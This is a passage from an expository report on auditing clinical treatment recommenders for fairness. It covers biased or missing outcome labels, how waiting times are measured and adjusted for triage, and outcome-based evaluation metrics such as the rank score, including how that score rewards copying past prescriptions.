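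Yan proposes estimating how many outcomes a hospital misses by using outside data that capture all of them, such as insurance claims. The method reweights the patients in the outside data to resemble the hospital's own, so nobody has to link individual records. An auditor could do this separately for each group, provided the claims cover similar people, but could learn little about uninsured patients from the claims of insured ones.

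Statistical methods for filling in missing data can't be trusted to remove disparities either. *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* tested several at a single site, on a model used to direct palliative care, and none eliminated the existing disparities in its predictions. The largest disparities came from a common method that adds inputs marking which values are missing, and they would have directed more palliative care resources to white patients.

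### Errors in the recorded outcome

Recorded outcomes may be less accurate for one group than another. Petersen and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If errors are completely random within a group, a model can still learn the right pattern, but it will appear less accurate in the group with more errors. They cite chest X-ray data in which the oldest patients had the most label errors. An auditor who finds that a system performs worst for old people should therefore have experts recheck a sample of labels from each age group before attributing the difference to the system.

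Systematic errors, or label bias, can make a model worse when developers give it more information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show when this happens. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Ỹ* the recorded one, *X* the inputs a model already has and *Z* an input that developers might add. Adding *Z* will make predictions of the true outcome worse if, on average among patients with the same *X*,

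Cov(*Z*, *Ỹ* | *X*) > 0 and Cov(*Z*, *Y* | *X*) < 0

or if both signs are reversed. In words, *Z* goes up with the recorded outcome but down with the true one. (The proof measures accuracy by squared error and assumes that the prediction changes linearly with *Z*.)

Their main example uses arrests as a proxy for crime, but the same problem could arise in a hospital. Two patients might each have two asthma flare-ups in the hospital's records from last year. One lives next door and goes there every time, while the other lives far away and usually goes to a local clinic. The distant patient probably had more flare-ups than the records show, and so is likely to have more than the neighbour next year. But a model that uses patients' addresses will associate living nearby with more recorded flare-ups and give the neighbour the higher risk. Using addresses therefore improves its predictions of next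 year's records but worsens its predictions of patients' health.

Developers can calculate the first covariance from their data, but the second requires the true outcome or an assumption about it. If distance also affects how ill people become, leaving distance out may do more harm than good. An auditor who suspects an input of this kind could interview a sample of patients about their actual flare-ups, then use their answers to check whether the model is more accurate with or without the input.

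### Using patients' own reports of pain

Patients know some outcomes best. Doctors commonly grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Researchers developed the scale decades ago by studying white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the scale might miss damage inside the knee.

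In 2021, a team from several US universities tested these explanations by training a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays. The data covered 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, with 36,369 observations of individual knees over four years. A questionnaire about everyday movements gave each knee a pain score from 0 to 100. The researchers trained the network on 2,877 people and tested it on the other 1,295. They measured how much of the pain gap between groups remained after adjusting for either the radiologist's grade or the network's prediction.

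| Gap in pain score | No adjustment | Adjusted for radiologist's grade | Adjusted for network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and non-Black patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologist's grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's prediction accounted for 43%. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it had not simply learned to recognise race from the images. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network accounted for only 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for equally large training sets that included them.

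An auditor who took the radiologist's grade as the truth would have concluded that most of Black patients' extra pain had nothing to do with the knee, and might have accepted their lower rates of knee surgery. The researchers estimated that using the network's prediction instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative because they neither observed how surgeons decide nor tested whether these patients would benefit.

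The network also left more than half of the racial gap unexplained, and it accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. Nobody knows which features of the X-rays it used, and the findings need confirmation in other populations. Other research indicates that racial differences in pain shrink or lose statistical significance after adjustment for social environment, so both explanations may be partly right.

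Pain reports are also an imperfect measure of treatment success, because the auditor needs scores from both before and after treatment, and people from different groups may use the scale differently. The knee study partly avoided the second problem because its network could learn only from pain related to something visible in the X-ray, a check that an auditor with only questionnaires doesn't have.

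### Why a high success rate can reflect easy patients

The success rate among treated patients can mislead even when the outcomes for everyone treated are accurate. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) discusses what happened after New York published hospitals' death rates from heart surgery. According to earlier research by Dranove and colleagues, hospitals had an incentive to operate on the healthiest patients, and severely ill patients fared much worse.

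Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with mild heart disease and 100 with severe disease. Without surgery, 95 of the patients with mild disease and 50 of those with severe disease would survive. With surgery, 96 and 70 would survive.

| Who gets surgery | Survival among treated patients | Average gain per treated patient | Additional survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases only | 96% | 1 point | 1 |
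| Severe cases only | 70% | 20 points | 20 |
| Everyone | 83% | 10.5 points | 21 |

The survival rate is highest if the hospital operates only on people who hardly need it. It can even reward harmful operations, because a patient whose chance of survival falls from 99% to 97% still improves the average. Subtracting the survival expected without surgery removes this incentive, but the average gain still favours treating only the patients who benefit most. Only the total in the last column rewards treating everyone who benefits:

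total gain = sum over treated patients of (observed outcome − expected outcome without treatment)

If a recommender system suggests surgery for severe cases in group 0 but only for mild cases in group 1, its success rate will be higher in group 1, even though it does less good there. To compare groups of different sizes, an auditor can divide each group's total gain by the number of its patients who might have needed surgery, including those who didn't get it.

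The difficulty is estimating how treated patients would have fared without treatment. This is a potential outcome, the outcome a patient would have under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. Wang and colleagues show that even an unbiased estimate may not be enough if the hospital knows more about its patients than the regulator does, and that using every recorded characteristic can make the problem worse. Their mathematical model assumes that hospitals care only about the measure, so it shows that an incentive exists but not how strongly real hospitals respond to it.

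### Choosing an endpoint

An endpoint is the event or measurement that an evaluation uses to judge success. The main candidates have quite different weaknesses.

| Endpoint | Validity | Delay | Patients likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Unambiguous, but irrelevant to most treatments | Days to many years | Few, if the auditor can use national death records |
| Function, such as grip strength | Close to what patients want from treatment | Weeks to months | Those who miss the follow-up visit |
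| Symptoms, such as pain | Patients know best, but may use scales differently | Days to months | Those who don't answer or cannot read the questionnaire |
| Laboratory values, such as HbA1c | Indirect, because they stand in for later illness | Hours to months | Those whom nobody retested |

Mortality is the natural outcome to measure for heart surgery, but it is useless for wrist X-rays. Laboratory values suit diabetes because complications take years to appear, though a patient can reach a good HbA1c and still feel worse because of the drug's side effects. For some treatments, no endpoint works well. Mei and colleagues give the example of antibiotics for fever, where doctors may never learn whether a patient needed them because many fevers pass without treatment.

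For the wrist X-rays, the auditor could phone a random sample of patients three months after their injury and ask about pain and everyday tasks, instead of using routine records. If 200 patients in each group responded and about 70% had recovered, she would have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-percentage-point gap in recovery rates. She would probably miss a five-point gap, and would need about 1,300 responses per group for the same chance of detecting it.

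## Defining and measuring waiting time

Auditors can measure waiting times without contacting patients, because hospital software records the time of each request and each examination. The figures are available within days and are easy to interpret, since a shorter wait is better. But two auditors can still get different waiting times from the same records, and a gap between groups can be fair or unfair depending on how urgently the patients needed care.

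### Starting and stopping the clock

For the woman with the sore wrist, the clock could start when she arrived or when the physician requested the X-ray. If it starts at the request, her recorded wait leaves out the time the physician took to make it, whether that was ten minutes or three hours. Imaging studies have used both starting points. *Root Cause Analysis of Delayed Emergency Department Computed Tomography Scans* (Dhanik, Stenson and colleagues, 2024) timed 5,685 CT scans from order to completion and found a median of 108 minutes. *Association Between Sociodemographic Disparities and Door to Computerized Tomography Time* (Hsieh, Tzeng and colleagues, 2025) started the clock at arrival, because US guidelines recommend a brain scan within 25 minutes of arrival for a suspected stroke.

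For a recommender, the most relevant interval may be short. At Schlör and Hotho's hospital, a recommender for the assistants would directly affect only the time between the physician's request and the refined request. The later wait for the scanner depends mostly on staff and equipment. Requests made by phone may have no recorded starting time, so if some wards phone more often than others, more of their patients will be missing from the audit.

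A recommender can also shorten waits in a way that harms patients. Suppose it recommends a plain X-ray for patients in group 1 and a CT scan for equally injured patients in group 0. Group 1 will probably wait less, because X-ray machines tend to be free sooner. The auditor should check which examinations patients got before counting a shorter wait as a benefit.

A study must also define when the wait ends. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* (Carreras Tartak, Grossestreuer and colleagues, 2025) measured the wait until a physician claimed the patient in the computer system, using 93,728 visits to a Boston hospital. By this measure, patients who preferred a language other than English waited about five minutes longer than English speakers, after adjustment for age, sex and triage score. Some of these patients then had to wait for an interpreter,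 so the true gap may be larger.

For planned operations, an auditor may need to measure both the wait from referral to joining the list for surgery and the wait from joining the list to the operation. Kasteridis, Siciliani and Sivey (2026), in *Waiting Time Prioritisation for Public and Private Providers*, examined hip replacements in England. In 2019/20, patients at public hospitals waited an average of 108 days to join the list, then another 121 days for the operation. An audit of the second wait alone would miss almost half of the total. The median first wait was only 49 days, which shows how much a minority of very long waits can raise an average.

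Some long gaps between request and examination are deliberate. If a clinician asks for a repeat heart scan in six months, NHS England's *Reporting Diagnostic Activity and Waiting Times DM01 in Echocardiography* (2023) tells hospitals not to count those six months as waiting unless the scan becomes overdue. Without such a rule, a group with more patients under surveillance would appear to wait longer. Missed appointments and delays that patients request also need rules, and NHS England's *Recording and reporting RTT waiting times guidance Accompanying FAQs* (2025) covers both. If a hospital restarts the waiting time clock after a missed appointment, waits will look shorter in groups that find it harder to attend.

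### Patients who are still waiting, leave or die

Suppose a hospital refers 100 patients in each group for an MRI scan on the same day. Thirty days later, it has scanned 80 patients in group 0 and 40 in group 1, all on day 10. The average completed wait is 10 days in both groups, but 20 patients in group 0 and 60 in group 1 are still waiting. An auditor who uses only completed scans will miss this inequality.

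Counting only the people in the queue overrepresents long waits, because patients with long waits are more likely to be in the queue on any given day. If one patient a day joins for a 1-day wait and another for a 30-day wait, the long waiters are half of all patients but about 97% of those in the queue. The English statistics described in NHS England's *Diagnostics Waiting Times and Activity (DM01)* count patients this way. They record how long patients have been waiting for 15 kinds of test at the end of each month, and the standard is that fewer than 1% should have waited six weeks or more. This is a reasonable way to monitor a backlog.

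Time-to-event methods use complete and incomplete waits together. The usual starting point is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of patients still waiting after *t* days:

*S*(*t*) = product over examination days up to *t* of (1 − *d* / *n*)

Here *d* is the number of patients examined on a given day and *n* is the number who were still waiting just before. Suppose a hospital scans 20 of 100 waiting patients on day 5. Another 20 move away on day 8, which leaves 60, and the hospital scans 30 of those on day 10. The estimated share still waiting after day 10 is (1 − 20/100) × (1 − 30/60), or 40%. The patients who moved away count as waiting until day 8, after which the method assumes that they would have waited about as long as those who stayed.

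That assumption is reasonable for people who moved house. It is doubtful for people who left because they felt worse or could pay for a private scan, and it makes no sense for people who died. If the 20 patients had died on day 8, the auditor should report that by day 10 the hospital had scanned 50%, 20% had died and 30% were still waiting. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share scanned would be 60%, because it treats patients who died as if they could still have been scanned. No method of this kind helps with patients whom nobody referred, since they have no referral date from which to measure a wait, just as untested patients have no result.

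In many emergency departments, some patients leave before they see a doctor. Carreras Tartak and colleagues excluded visits with missing times, which removed about 9% of the total (they report 1%). If patients in one group leave more often because they wait longer, excluding them will make the gap in waiting times between groups look smaller.

Jute and Stålhammar (2025), in *Nationwide analysis of sex differences in waiting times for cataract surgery*, plotted the share of patients still waiting over time for 1.4 million Swedish patients. Thirty days after the assessment, 64.9% of women and 62.2% of men were still waiting. The median wait was 47 days for women and 43 days for men. Because the register contains only people who had the operation, the curves leave out anyone who died or gave up while waiting.

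Their paper also shows how easily an auditor could misread the next step, a Cox regression. This model gives a hazard ratio, which here compares the rates at which waiting patients get their operation, so a ratio below 1 means a longer wait. The published table gives men a ratio of 0.94 relative to women, which contradicts the curves. The text describes a ratio of 0.88 for people with diabetes as a shorter wait, although another model in the paper estimates that their wait is 9.6 days longer. Time ratios are harder to misread, since a ratio of 1.2 means that waits are 20% longer. *Outsourcing National Health Service Surgery to the Private Sector* used them for hip and knee replacements in England.

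### Urgency and the triage score

Most records contain only one measure of urgency, the triage score that staff assign when a patient arrives. In an invented example, urgent patients wait 1 day and routine patients wait 10.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rate as urgent (1-day wait) | 50 patients | 20 patients |
| Staff rate as routine (10-day wait) | 50 patients | 80 patients |
| Average wait | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
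| Average wait among those rated urgent | 1 day | 1 day |
| Average wait among those rated routine | 10 days | 10 days |

Group 1 waits 2.7 days longer on average, but there is no gap within either class. If the ratings are correct, the hospital has treated both groups fairly and the difference arises because fewer patients in group 1 are urgent.

But suppose that half of the patients in group 1 were truly urgent, as in group 0, and staff recognised only 20 of those 50. The other 30 waited 10 days. For truly urgent patients,

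average wait = 1 × P(rated urgent | truly urgent) + 10 × P(rated routine | truly urgent)

In group 1 this is 1 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6, or 6.4 days, compared with 1 day in group 0. The recorded waiting times and ratings are the same as before. An auditor who adjusts for the rating will find no gap in either case, because the adjustment removes the step at which staff treated the groups differently.

The auditor needs to adjust for true urgency, but a triage score is a past decision and may contain the unfairness she is looking for. If she leaves it out, she will blame the hospital for differences in waiting time that come from real differences in urgency. In the Boston study by Carreras Tartak and colleagues, the median wait for a physician was 31 minutes for Black patients and 24 for White patients. Adjusting for age, sex and triage score reduced the difference from 7 minutes to about 3. The auditor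 can't tell from the records how much of that reduction comes from real differences in urgency and how much from biased scores.

As with untested patients, later events can help the auditor check the ratings. If patients rated as routine die or need intensive care more often in group 1 than in group 0, staff may have underrated their urgency in group 1. The longer wait might also have caused some of those deaths, so this check works best with events that a few extra hours of waiting could not have caused.

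### Four ways to compare waits

| Comparison | What the auditor can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crude waits | Any gap, whatever its cause | Groups may differ in urgency |
| Waits within an urgency class | Unequal treatment after triage | Biased ratings stay hidden |
| Share of patients beyond a clinical maximum | Waits that doctors consider too long | A wait just over the limit counts the same as a very long one |
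| Waits adjusted for measures independent of staff judgement | Biased ratings as well as unequal treatment after triage | The measures may miss part of what makes a case urgent |

Comparing unadjusted waits can give the wrong direction for a disparity. Malmer, Fällman and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Patient Sociodemographic Characteristics Are Associated With Waiting Time to Physician Assessment*, studied 1.74 million emergency visits in Stockholm. Before adjustment, patients aged 80 or over waited 12% less than those under 40. After adjustment for triage priority, complaint, hospital, crowding and other factors, they waited 7% longer. The adjusted wait was also 6% longer for people born outside the EU and the Nordic countries than for people born in Sweden, and 1% longer for women than for men.

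Crude figures are still worth publishing because they are often the only ones available for a whole country. According to BBC News' *'Unfair' NHS wait lists revealed in official report*, 3.1% of patients from the most deprived areas on English waiting lists had waited more than a year in June 2025, compared with 2.7% of those from the least deprived areas. The Health Foundation's *Equal waiting for elective care?* (2026) reports that inequalities persisted until April 2026 even though the share of patients waiting less than 18 weeks rose in every socioeconomic group. Neither finding shows whether patients with the same need waited equally long.

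**Waits within an urgency class** are the closest match to what Malmer and colleagues measure. There is reason for caution, because their earlier research found that age improves predictions of death even among patients with the same triage priority. Older patients in a class are at higher risk than younger ones, so even equal waits within the class would be too long for them.

Broad urgency classes cause similar problems. *MRI Waiting Time Disparities in Saudi Public Hospitals* (Alzughaibi, Kaaki and colleagues, 2026) analysed 35,934 completed scans at two hospitals, where the referring clinician marked each request as emergency or non-emergency. The median emergency wait was about one day for both sexes, but the median non-emergency wait was 14.9 days for women and 10.8 for men. Non-emergency scans made up 97% of the total and ranged from routine checks to cases in which delay could be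 serious. Without adjustment for the reason for the scan, the difference might reflect how urgent the women's conditions were, how the hospitals scheduled their scans, or clinicians' failure to mark some of their requests as emergencies.

**A clinical maximum** can be used without ranking every patient. In the stroke study of five Texas emergency departments, only 19% of patients had a CT scan within the 25-minute target. The odds of missing the target were higher for Black patients than for White patients (odds ratio 1.35) and for Hispanic patients than for non-Hispanic patients (1.20). If 78% of White patients missed it, an odds ratio of 1.35 would mean that about 83% of Black patients did. Hsieh and colleagues had no data on whether patients came by ambulance, which often gives the hospital time to prepare. They also included only patients whom a physician suspected of having a stroke,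 so patients with unrecognised strokes are missing.

**Independent measures** are the most useful where they exist. Before a hip replacement in England, patients answer 12 questions about pain and movement, which give a score from 0 (worst) to 48 (best). Kasteridis and colleagues used this score to compare patients with equally severe symptoms. They generally found no difference in surgical waits between poorer and richer areas before the pandemic, but in 2020/21, patients from the most deprived fifth of areas waited more than 20 days longer than those from the least deprived fifth.

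The pandemic result is less certain, because only 38% of patients completed the questionnaire that year, down from at least 60%. The analysis also compares patients of the same surgeon, so it can't detect a gap caused by poorer patients going to surgeons with longer waits. The choice of comparison changed the result in *Socioeconomic inequalities in waiting times for breast cancer surgery* (Matias, Santos and colleagues, 2024). During the pandemic, women from the most deprived areas waited 0.7 days longer than other women at the same hospital, but the difference disappeared in a comparison across all hospitals, possibly because poorer women more often went to hospitals with shorter waits.

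The Swedish cataract study used eyesight, tested with a standard letter chart, as its independent measure. Women waited longer than men at every level of eyesight, and about 3.3 days longer after adjustment for age, other conditions and region. But a letter chart doesn't measure how much someone depends on good vision, and patients' preferences about surgery dates may explain part of the gap.

Emergency departments rarely have a single measure as good as these, but they record vital signs. *Racial Disparities in Door-to-Clinician Time for Cardiac Chest Pain* (Awad, Raju and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,925 visits to one hospital. Hispanic patients waited 22% longer than White patients after adjustment for vital signs, triage score and other factors, according to a letter about the study, *Regarding Racial Disparities in Door-to-Clinician Time for Cardiac Chest Pain* (Ventura, Cabanilla and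 Denton, 2026). An auditor could run such an analysis with and without the triage score. If adding the score shrinks the gap a lot, she should examine how staff assigned it.

Carreras Tartak and colleagues compared two kinds of urgent call at their hospital. Staff make the first mainly on fixed criteria, such as abnormal vital signs, and can make the second simply because a patient worries them. Black patients had lower odds than White patients of getting either call, with an odds ratio of 0.88 for the first and 0.72 for the second. The larger difference for the second call is what one would expect if bias entered through staff judgement, but the researchers did not adjust for patients' complaints or other illnesses.

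### Why one average would mislead

A group can fare differently at successive stages of one visit, as Coggan, Bischops and colleagues (2026) show in *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*. They analysed 339,400 emergency visits to a Boston children's hospital between 2019 and 2024, matching visits by Black and White children on characteristics such as complaint, insurance, neighbourhood deprivation and medical history.

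Black children had lower odds of an "emergent" rating, the second most urgent of five (odds ratio 0.70). If 30% of White children got this rating, about 23% of comparable Black children would. They also had lower odds of admission to hospital, and the size of that difference depended on the adjustment:

| Adjustment | Odds ratio for admission, Black and White children |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Child's characteristics, such as age, insurance and earlier diagnoses | 0.56 |
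| Also the visit, including complaint, vital signs and triage score | 0.77 |

The researchers emphasise the last figure, which may understate the problem. It compares children with the same triage score, so it leaves out any effect of biased scores on admission. But the complaint and vital signs are legitimate reasons for a different decision, and the table doesn't separate their contribution from that of the score. The gaps in admission were widest among children with normal vital signs, for whom clinicians have the most discretion.

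Black children who were admitted spent about 40 minutes longer in the emergency department than matched White children, including about 20 extra minutes after the decision to admit them. Those who went home left about 9 minutes sooner. Only 12.5% of Black children's visits ended in admission, so if the same share applied to both groups, the average difference would be

0.125 × 40 − 0.875 × 9 = −2.9 minutes

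An auditor who looked only at this average would conclude that Black children got through slightly faster, and would miss the long delay for the children who were probably the sickest.

The shorter stay before discharge is not necessarily an advantage either. Coggan and colleagues measured the whole stay rather than the time until a doctor saw the child, so their figures include both waiting and care. Black children had lower odds of getting intravenous medication (odds ratio 0.76), and a child who gets less treatment can leave sooner. An auditor would need separate times for triage, the first contact with a doctor, each test and the decision to admit or discharge to tell shorter waits from less treatment.

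### When a longer wait does harm

With more than a million patients, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Jute and Stålhammar think the extra days that Swedish women wait for cataract surgery are unlikely to have a major effect on their health, because cataracts usually develop slowly. In a suspected stroke, by contrast, minutes matter, because doctors can't give a clot-dissolving drug until they have a brain scan.

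The evidence on whether longer waits for treatment reduce cancer survival is mixed. Matias and colleagues cite a systematic review that linked longer waits to higher mortality, but also an English study that found no link with five-year survival among patients treated within the 62-day target. A gap of 0.7 days in an average wait of about three weeks is therefore unlikely to cause many deaths, but a gap of several weeks might.

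For operations that relieve pain, waiting does harm even if it doesn't affect the final result, because the patient spends longer in poor health. Kasteridis and colleagues calculate this loss as

health lost = improvement from the operation × extra waiting time

They measure the improvement on a scale where 0 is equivalent to death and 1 is full health. Patients with the worst hips gain 0.69 on average and those with the best gain 0.16. With a 30-day delay, patients in the first group therefore lose the equivalent of about 21 days in full health, and those in the second lose about 5. If one group of patients has worse hips than another, equal waits will harm it more.

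The same researchers estimate that making waits a fifth shorter for patients with the worst hips and a fifth longer for those with the best would add 183 years of full health across about 21,000 operations. The estimate barely changed when they allowed for some lasting damage from waiting.

An auditor can use this method to convert a gap in days into a gap in health if she knows how much each group benefits from treatment. It works less well for examinations, because delaying an X-ray that doesn't change the treatment does the patient little harm. Clinicians should therefore decide before the audit how large a gap would matter for each examination. It might be five minutes for a suspected stroke and two weeks for a routine knee scan.

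## Scoring recommendations by the outcomes of past patients

After choosing an outcome, an auditor still has to connect it to the recommendations. Cohort-based evaluation, which Schlör and Hotho suggested borrowing, does this by comparing the outcomes of past patients whose treatment matched what the system would have recommended with the outcomes of those whose treatment did not.

### One known outcome per patient

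Mei and colleagues give two examples of how an agreement audit can mislead. If a system recommends drug A and the physician prescribes it, the audit counts this as correct even if the patient does badly. If the system recommends drug B but the patient does well on drug C, the audit counts an error, although drug B might have worked even better.

They call this a partially observed ground truth, because the hospital knows how the patient did on the drug they took but not how they would have done on the alternatives. They contrast it with the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, where the organisers could check every prediction against a viewer's actual rating.

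### Matches, outcomes and five metrics

In a companion paper, *Outcome-driven evaluation metrics for treatment recommendation systems*, the same team proposed five metrics: precision, recall, accuracy, relative risk and odds ratio. Gräßer, Beckert and colleagues (2017), in *Therapy Decision Support Based on Recommender System Methods*, adopted the approach for the skin disease psoriasis and published the table behind it. Here it is with invented counts for 200 patients:

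| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment matched the recommendation | *a* = 80 ("true positive") | *b* = 20 ("false positive") |
| Treatment did not match | *c* = 60 ("false negative") | *d* = 40 ("true negative") |

Gräßer and colleagues also give the formula for precision. The other four formulas below are reconstructions that apply the standard definitions to the same table, so the originals may differ in detail.

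| Metric | Formula | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 80% | Success rate when the treatment matched |
| Recall | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | 57% | Share of all successes in which the treatment matched |
| Accuracy | (*a* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) | 60% | Share of patients in the two "true" cells |
| Relative risk | [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] | 1.33 | Success rate with a match divided by success rate without one |
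| Odds ratio | (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*) | 2.67 | The same comparison, using odds |

"Risk" here means the chance of a good outcome, so a value above 1 favours the system. The odds ratio is twice the relative risk in this example because good outcomes are common. An auditor who read it as "2.67 times as likely to recover" would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

Using these metrics, the team found that following guidelines was associated with better outcomes. This result offers some support for the guidelines, but it could also arise if physicians depart from them mainly for patients who are already difficult to treat. Rinott, Carmeli and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa had described such bias in treatment allocation as an inherent difficulty for software that predicts the outcomes of candidate treatments.

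Recall and accuracy also wrongly treat the bottom row of the table as showing what the recommended treatment would have done. The 60 patients who recovered on a different treatment count against the system even if the recommended one would have worked equally well, and the 40 who did badly count in its favour even if nothing would have helped them. Precision, relative risk and the odds ratio don't depend on this assumption, since they use only success rates or odds that the hospital observed.

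The metrics also differ for a system that perfectly copies past prescriptions. Its recall is 100%, and its precision and accuracy both equal the hospital's ordinary success rate. Its relative risk and odds ratio are undefined because the bottom row is empty. Undefined is the most sensible of these results, since a system that never disagrees with physicians provides no evidence about whether its disagreements would help.

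### How other evaluations have used past outcomes

Gräßer and colleagues tested their recommenders on 1,111 consultations with 213 psoriasis patients, who could receive any of 15 systemic therapies (drugs that act on the whole body). They scored each therapy from the physician's rating of its effect, the change in disease severity, and any side effects, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as a good outcome. Their combined recommender averaged a "precision" of 79.78% for its top three suggestions.

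The figure of 79.78% is hard to reconcile with the formula, because the ground truth included only therapies with a good outcome. Without bad outcomes, *b* is 0 and any system would have a precision of 100%. The figure therefore probably measures how well the top three suggestions matched therapies that had worked, which is closer to agreement with successful past decisions.

*A pharmaceutical therapy recommender system enabling shared decision-making* (Gräßer, Tesch and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar standard to 852 consultations. The aim was to recommend successful treatments rather than imitate the physician, so a recommendation earned credit only if the physician had prescribed that drug and it had worked. This rule gives a system no credit for copying failed prescriptions, but it also gives none for recommending a better drug that the patient never tried.

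The study compared two ways of finding similar past consultations. Cosine similarity was better at placing successful past prescriptions among the top three recommendations, largely because it found patients who had taken the same drugs. Euclidean distance scored worse on the recommendations but predicted outcomes much more accurately, although its accuracy figures rest on fewer cases because it more often had no prediction for the drug a patient took. An auditor who looked only at the recommendation score would have preferred cosine similarity, even though it was worse at predicting how patients would fare.

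*Personalizing Maintenance Rituximab in Follicular Lymphoma* evaluates a model that recommends for or against maintenance treatment for a slow-growing blood cancer. It compares disease progression between patients whose treatment matched the model's advice and those whose treatment did not, and does the same for standard guidelines. The researchers also sorted patients into scenarios to judge whether individual recommendations were plausible. If a patient received treatment as the model recommended and the cancer still progressed, they counted this as support for the recommendation, because the patient was evidently at high risk. In the table above, the same patient would be a "false positive".

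They also counted progression as support when a patient did not get the recommended treatment, so progression supports a recommendation to treat whether or not the patient was treated. A model that identified high-risk patients well would do well on this check even if the drug had no effect. The comparison of progression rates is more informative because it at least depends on what happened after different treatments.

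Developers can also end up measuring agreement with physicians without intending to. The evaluation in *A drug recommender system for the treatment of hypertension* aims for the potentially most successful drug rather than the physician's choice, but then compares the recommendations with those of five physicians for a set of written cases, so it has the advantages and weaknesses of an expert panel. *Effective Treatment Recommendations for Type 2 Diabetes Management Using Reinforcement Learning* uses patients' outcomes instead. It examines whether treatment for blood sugar, blood pressure and blood lipids agreed with the model's advice, and tracks both short-term control and long-term complications.

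### The rank score

The two-by-two table uses only whether a treatment matched. If a system ranks several treatments, its second choice may be almost as good as its first, and Mei and colleagues devised a score that gives partial credit. They applied it to three systems for type 2 diabetes, which they call engines:

- The guideline engine applies a computerised version of an English clinical guideline.
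- The patient-similarity engine ranks treatments by how many similar past patients took them.
- The outcome-prediction engine estimates the chance of a good outcome for each treatment and ranks them accordingly.

Let *m* be the number of treatment options and *k* the position of the treatment the patient actually got, where 1 is the top of the list. Then

score after a good outcome = (*m* − *k*) / (*m* − 1)

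score after a bad outcome = (*k* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

A system gets full marks for ranking a treatment first if it worked and last if it failed. If the treatment isn't on the list, *k* equals *m*. The overall score is the average over all encounters.

Their worked example has seven options, including metformin alone (option 1), insulin alone (option 6) and insulin with tablets (option 7). The patient took option 2, one of two types of blood sugar tablet, and had a good outcome. The last column adds what the scores would have been after a bad outcome.

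| System | Ranking of the options | Position of option 2 | Score | Score if the outcome had been bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline engine | 1 only | Not listed, so 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Patient-similarity engine | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 3, 5 | 2 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Outcome-prediction engine | 3, 2, 6, 4, 1, 7, 5 | 2 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Combination of all three | 2, 3, 1, 6, 4, 7, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The patient-similarity and outcome-prediction engines get the same score although they rank different drugs first. The similarity engine ranked metformin first because 40% of similar patients had taken it. The prediction engine ranked option 3 first, though only 1% of them had taken it. Nobody knows how this patient would have fared on either drug, and the score depends only on the position of the drug the patient took. The other six drugs could be in any order without affecting the score, so Mei and colleagues are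 too generous in describing their metric as having no information loss.

They tested the systems on their 3,150 diabetes encounters, using the HbA1c rule to decide which outcomes were good.

| System | Average rank score |
|---|---|
| Guideline engine | 0.6771 |
| Patient-similarity engine | 0.6815 |
| Outcome-prediction engine | 0.6062 |
| Best combination | 0.6917 |

The best combination uses a method called decision templates. For each drug option, it averages the three engines' outputs over past patients who took that option and did well. It then ranks the options for a new patient by how closely the engines' outputs match each average. Mei and colleagues conclude that combining engines is promising, though the gain over the patient-similarity engine was only about 0.01.

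### Why the score rewards copying

Mei and colleagues don't compare their systems with a perfect copy of past prescriptions, but their formula and counts are enough to calculate its score. A system that always ranks the prescribed treatment first gets 1 after every good outcome and 0 after every bad one. Since 2,574 of the outcomes were good, its average is

2,574 / 3,150 = 0.817

This is well above the best reported score of 0.6917, but such a system would add nothing to what physicians already do and would repeat all 576 prescriptions that had a bad outcome.

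No real system can know every prescription in advance, but one can get closer to this score by imitating physicians more closely. Let *s* be the share of good outcomes and *r* the average distance of the prescribed treatment from the top of the list, from 0 for first place to 1 for last. If the system cannot tell which prescriptions will work, so that *r* is the same after good and bad outcomes, its expected score is

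*s* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*) × *r* = *s* − (2*s* − 1) × *r*

For these patients the result is 0.817 − 0.634 × *r*. A random order would put the prescribed drug halfway down the list on average and score 0.5. A system with no information about which drugs work could match the best combination's score of 0.6917 by ranking the prescribed drug about 2.2 out of seven on average. It would match the outcome-prediction engine's score of 0.6062 by ranking the drug third on average.

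The outcome-prediction engine's low score is therefore ambiguous. Its predictions may have been poor. But it is the only one of the three engines designed to identify which drug would work for the patient, and it may have lost points for disagreeing with physicians more often, including when it was right.

The guideline engine's score is ambiguous for the same reason. If an engine names only one option per patient, its rank score equals the accuracy in the two-by-two table. An engine whose advice matched the prescription for 78% of patients would score about 0.677 even if the matching patients did no better than the rest. An auditor should therefore report how often each system agrees with past prescriptions, along with its rank score.

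The incentive reverses when treatment usually fails. With a success rate of 40%, a system that copies physicians perfectly scores 0.4, while one that always ranks the prescribed treatment last scores 0.6. The second system scores higher because it disagrees with physicians whose patients mostly did badly, though it may be no better at choosing treatments.

### Turning the scores into a fairness audit

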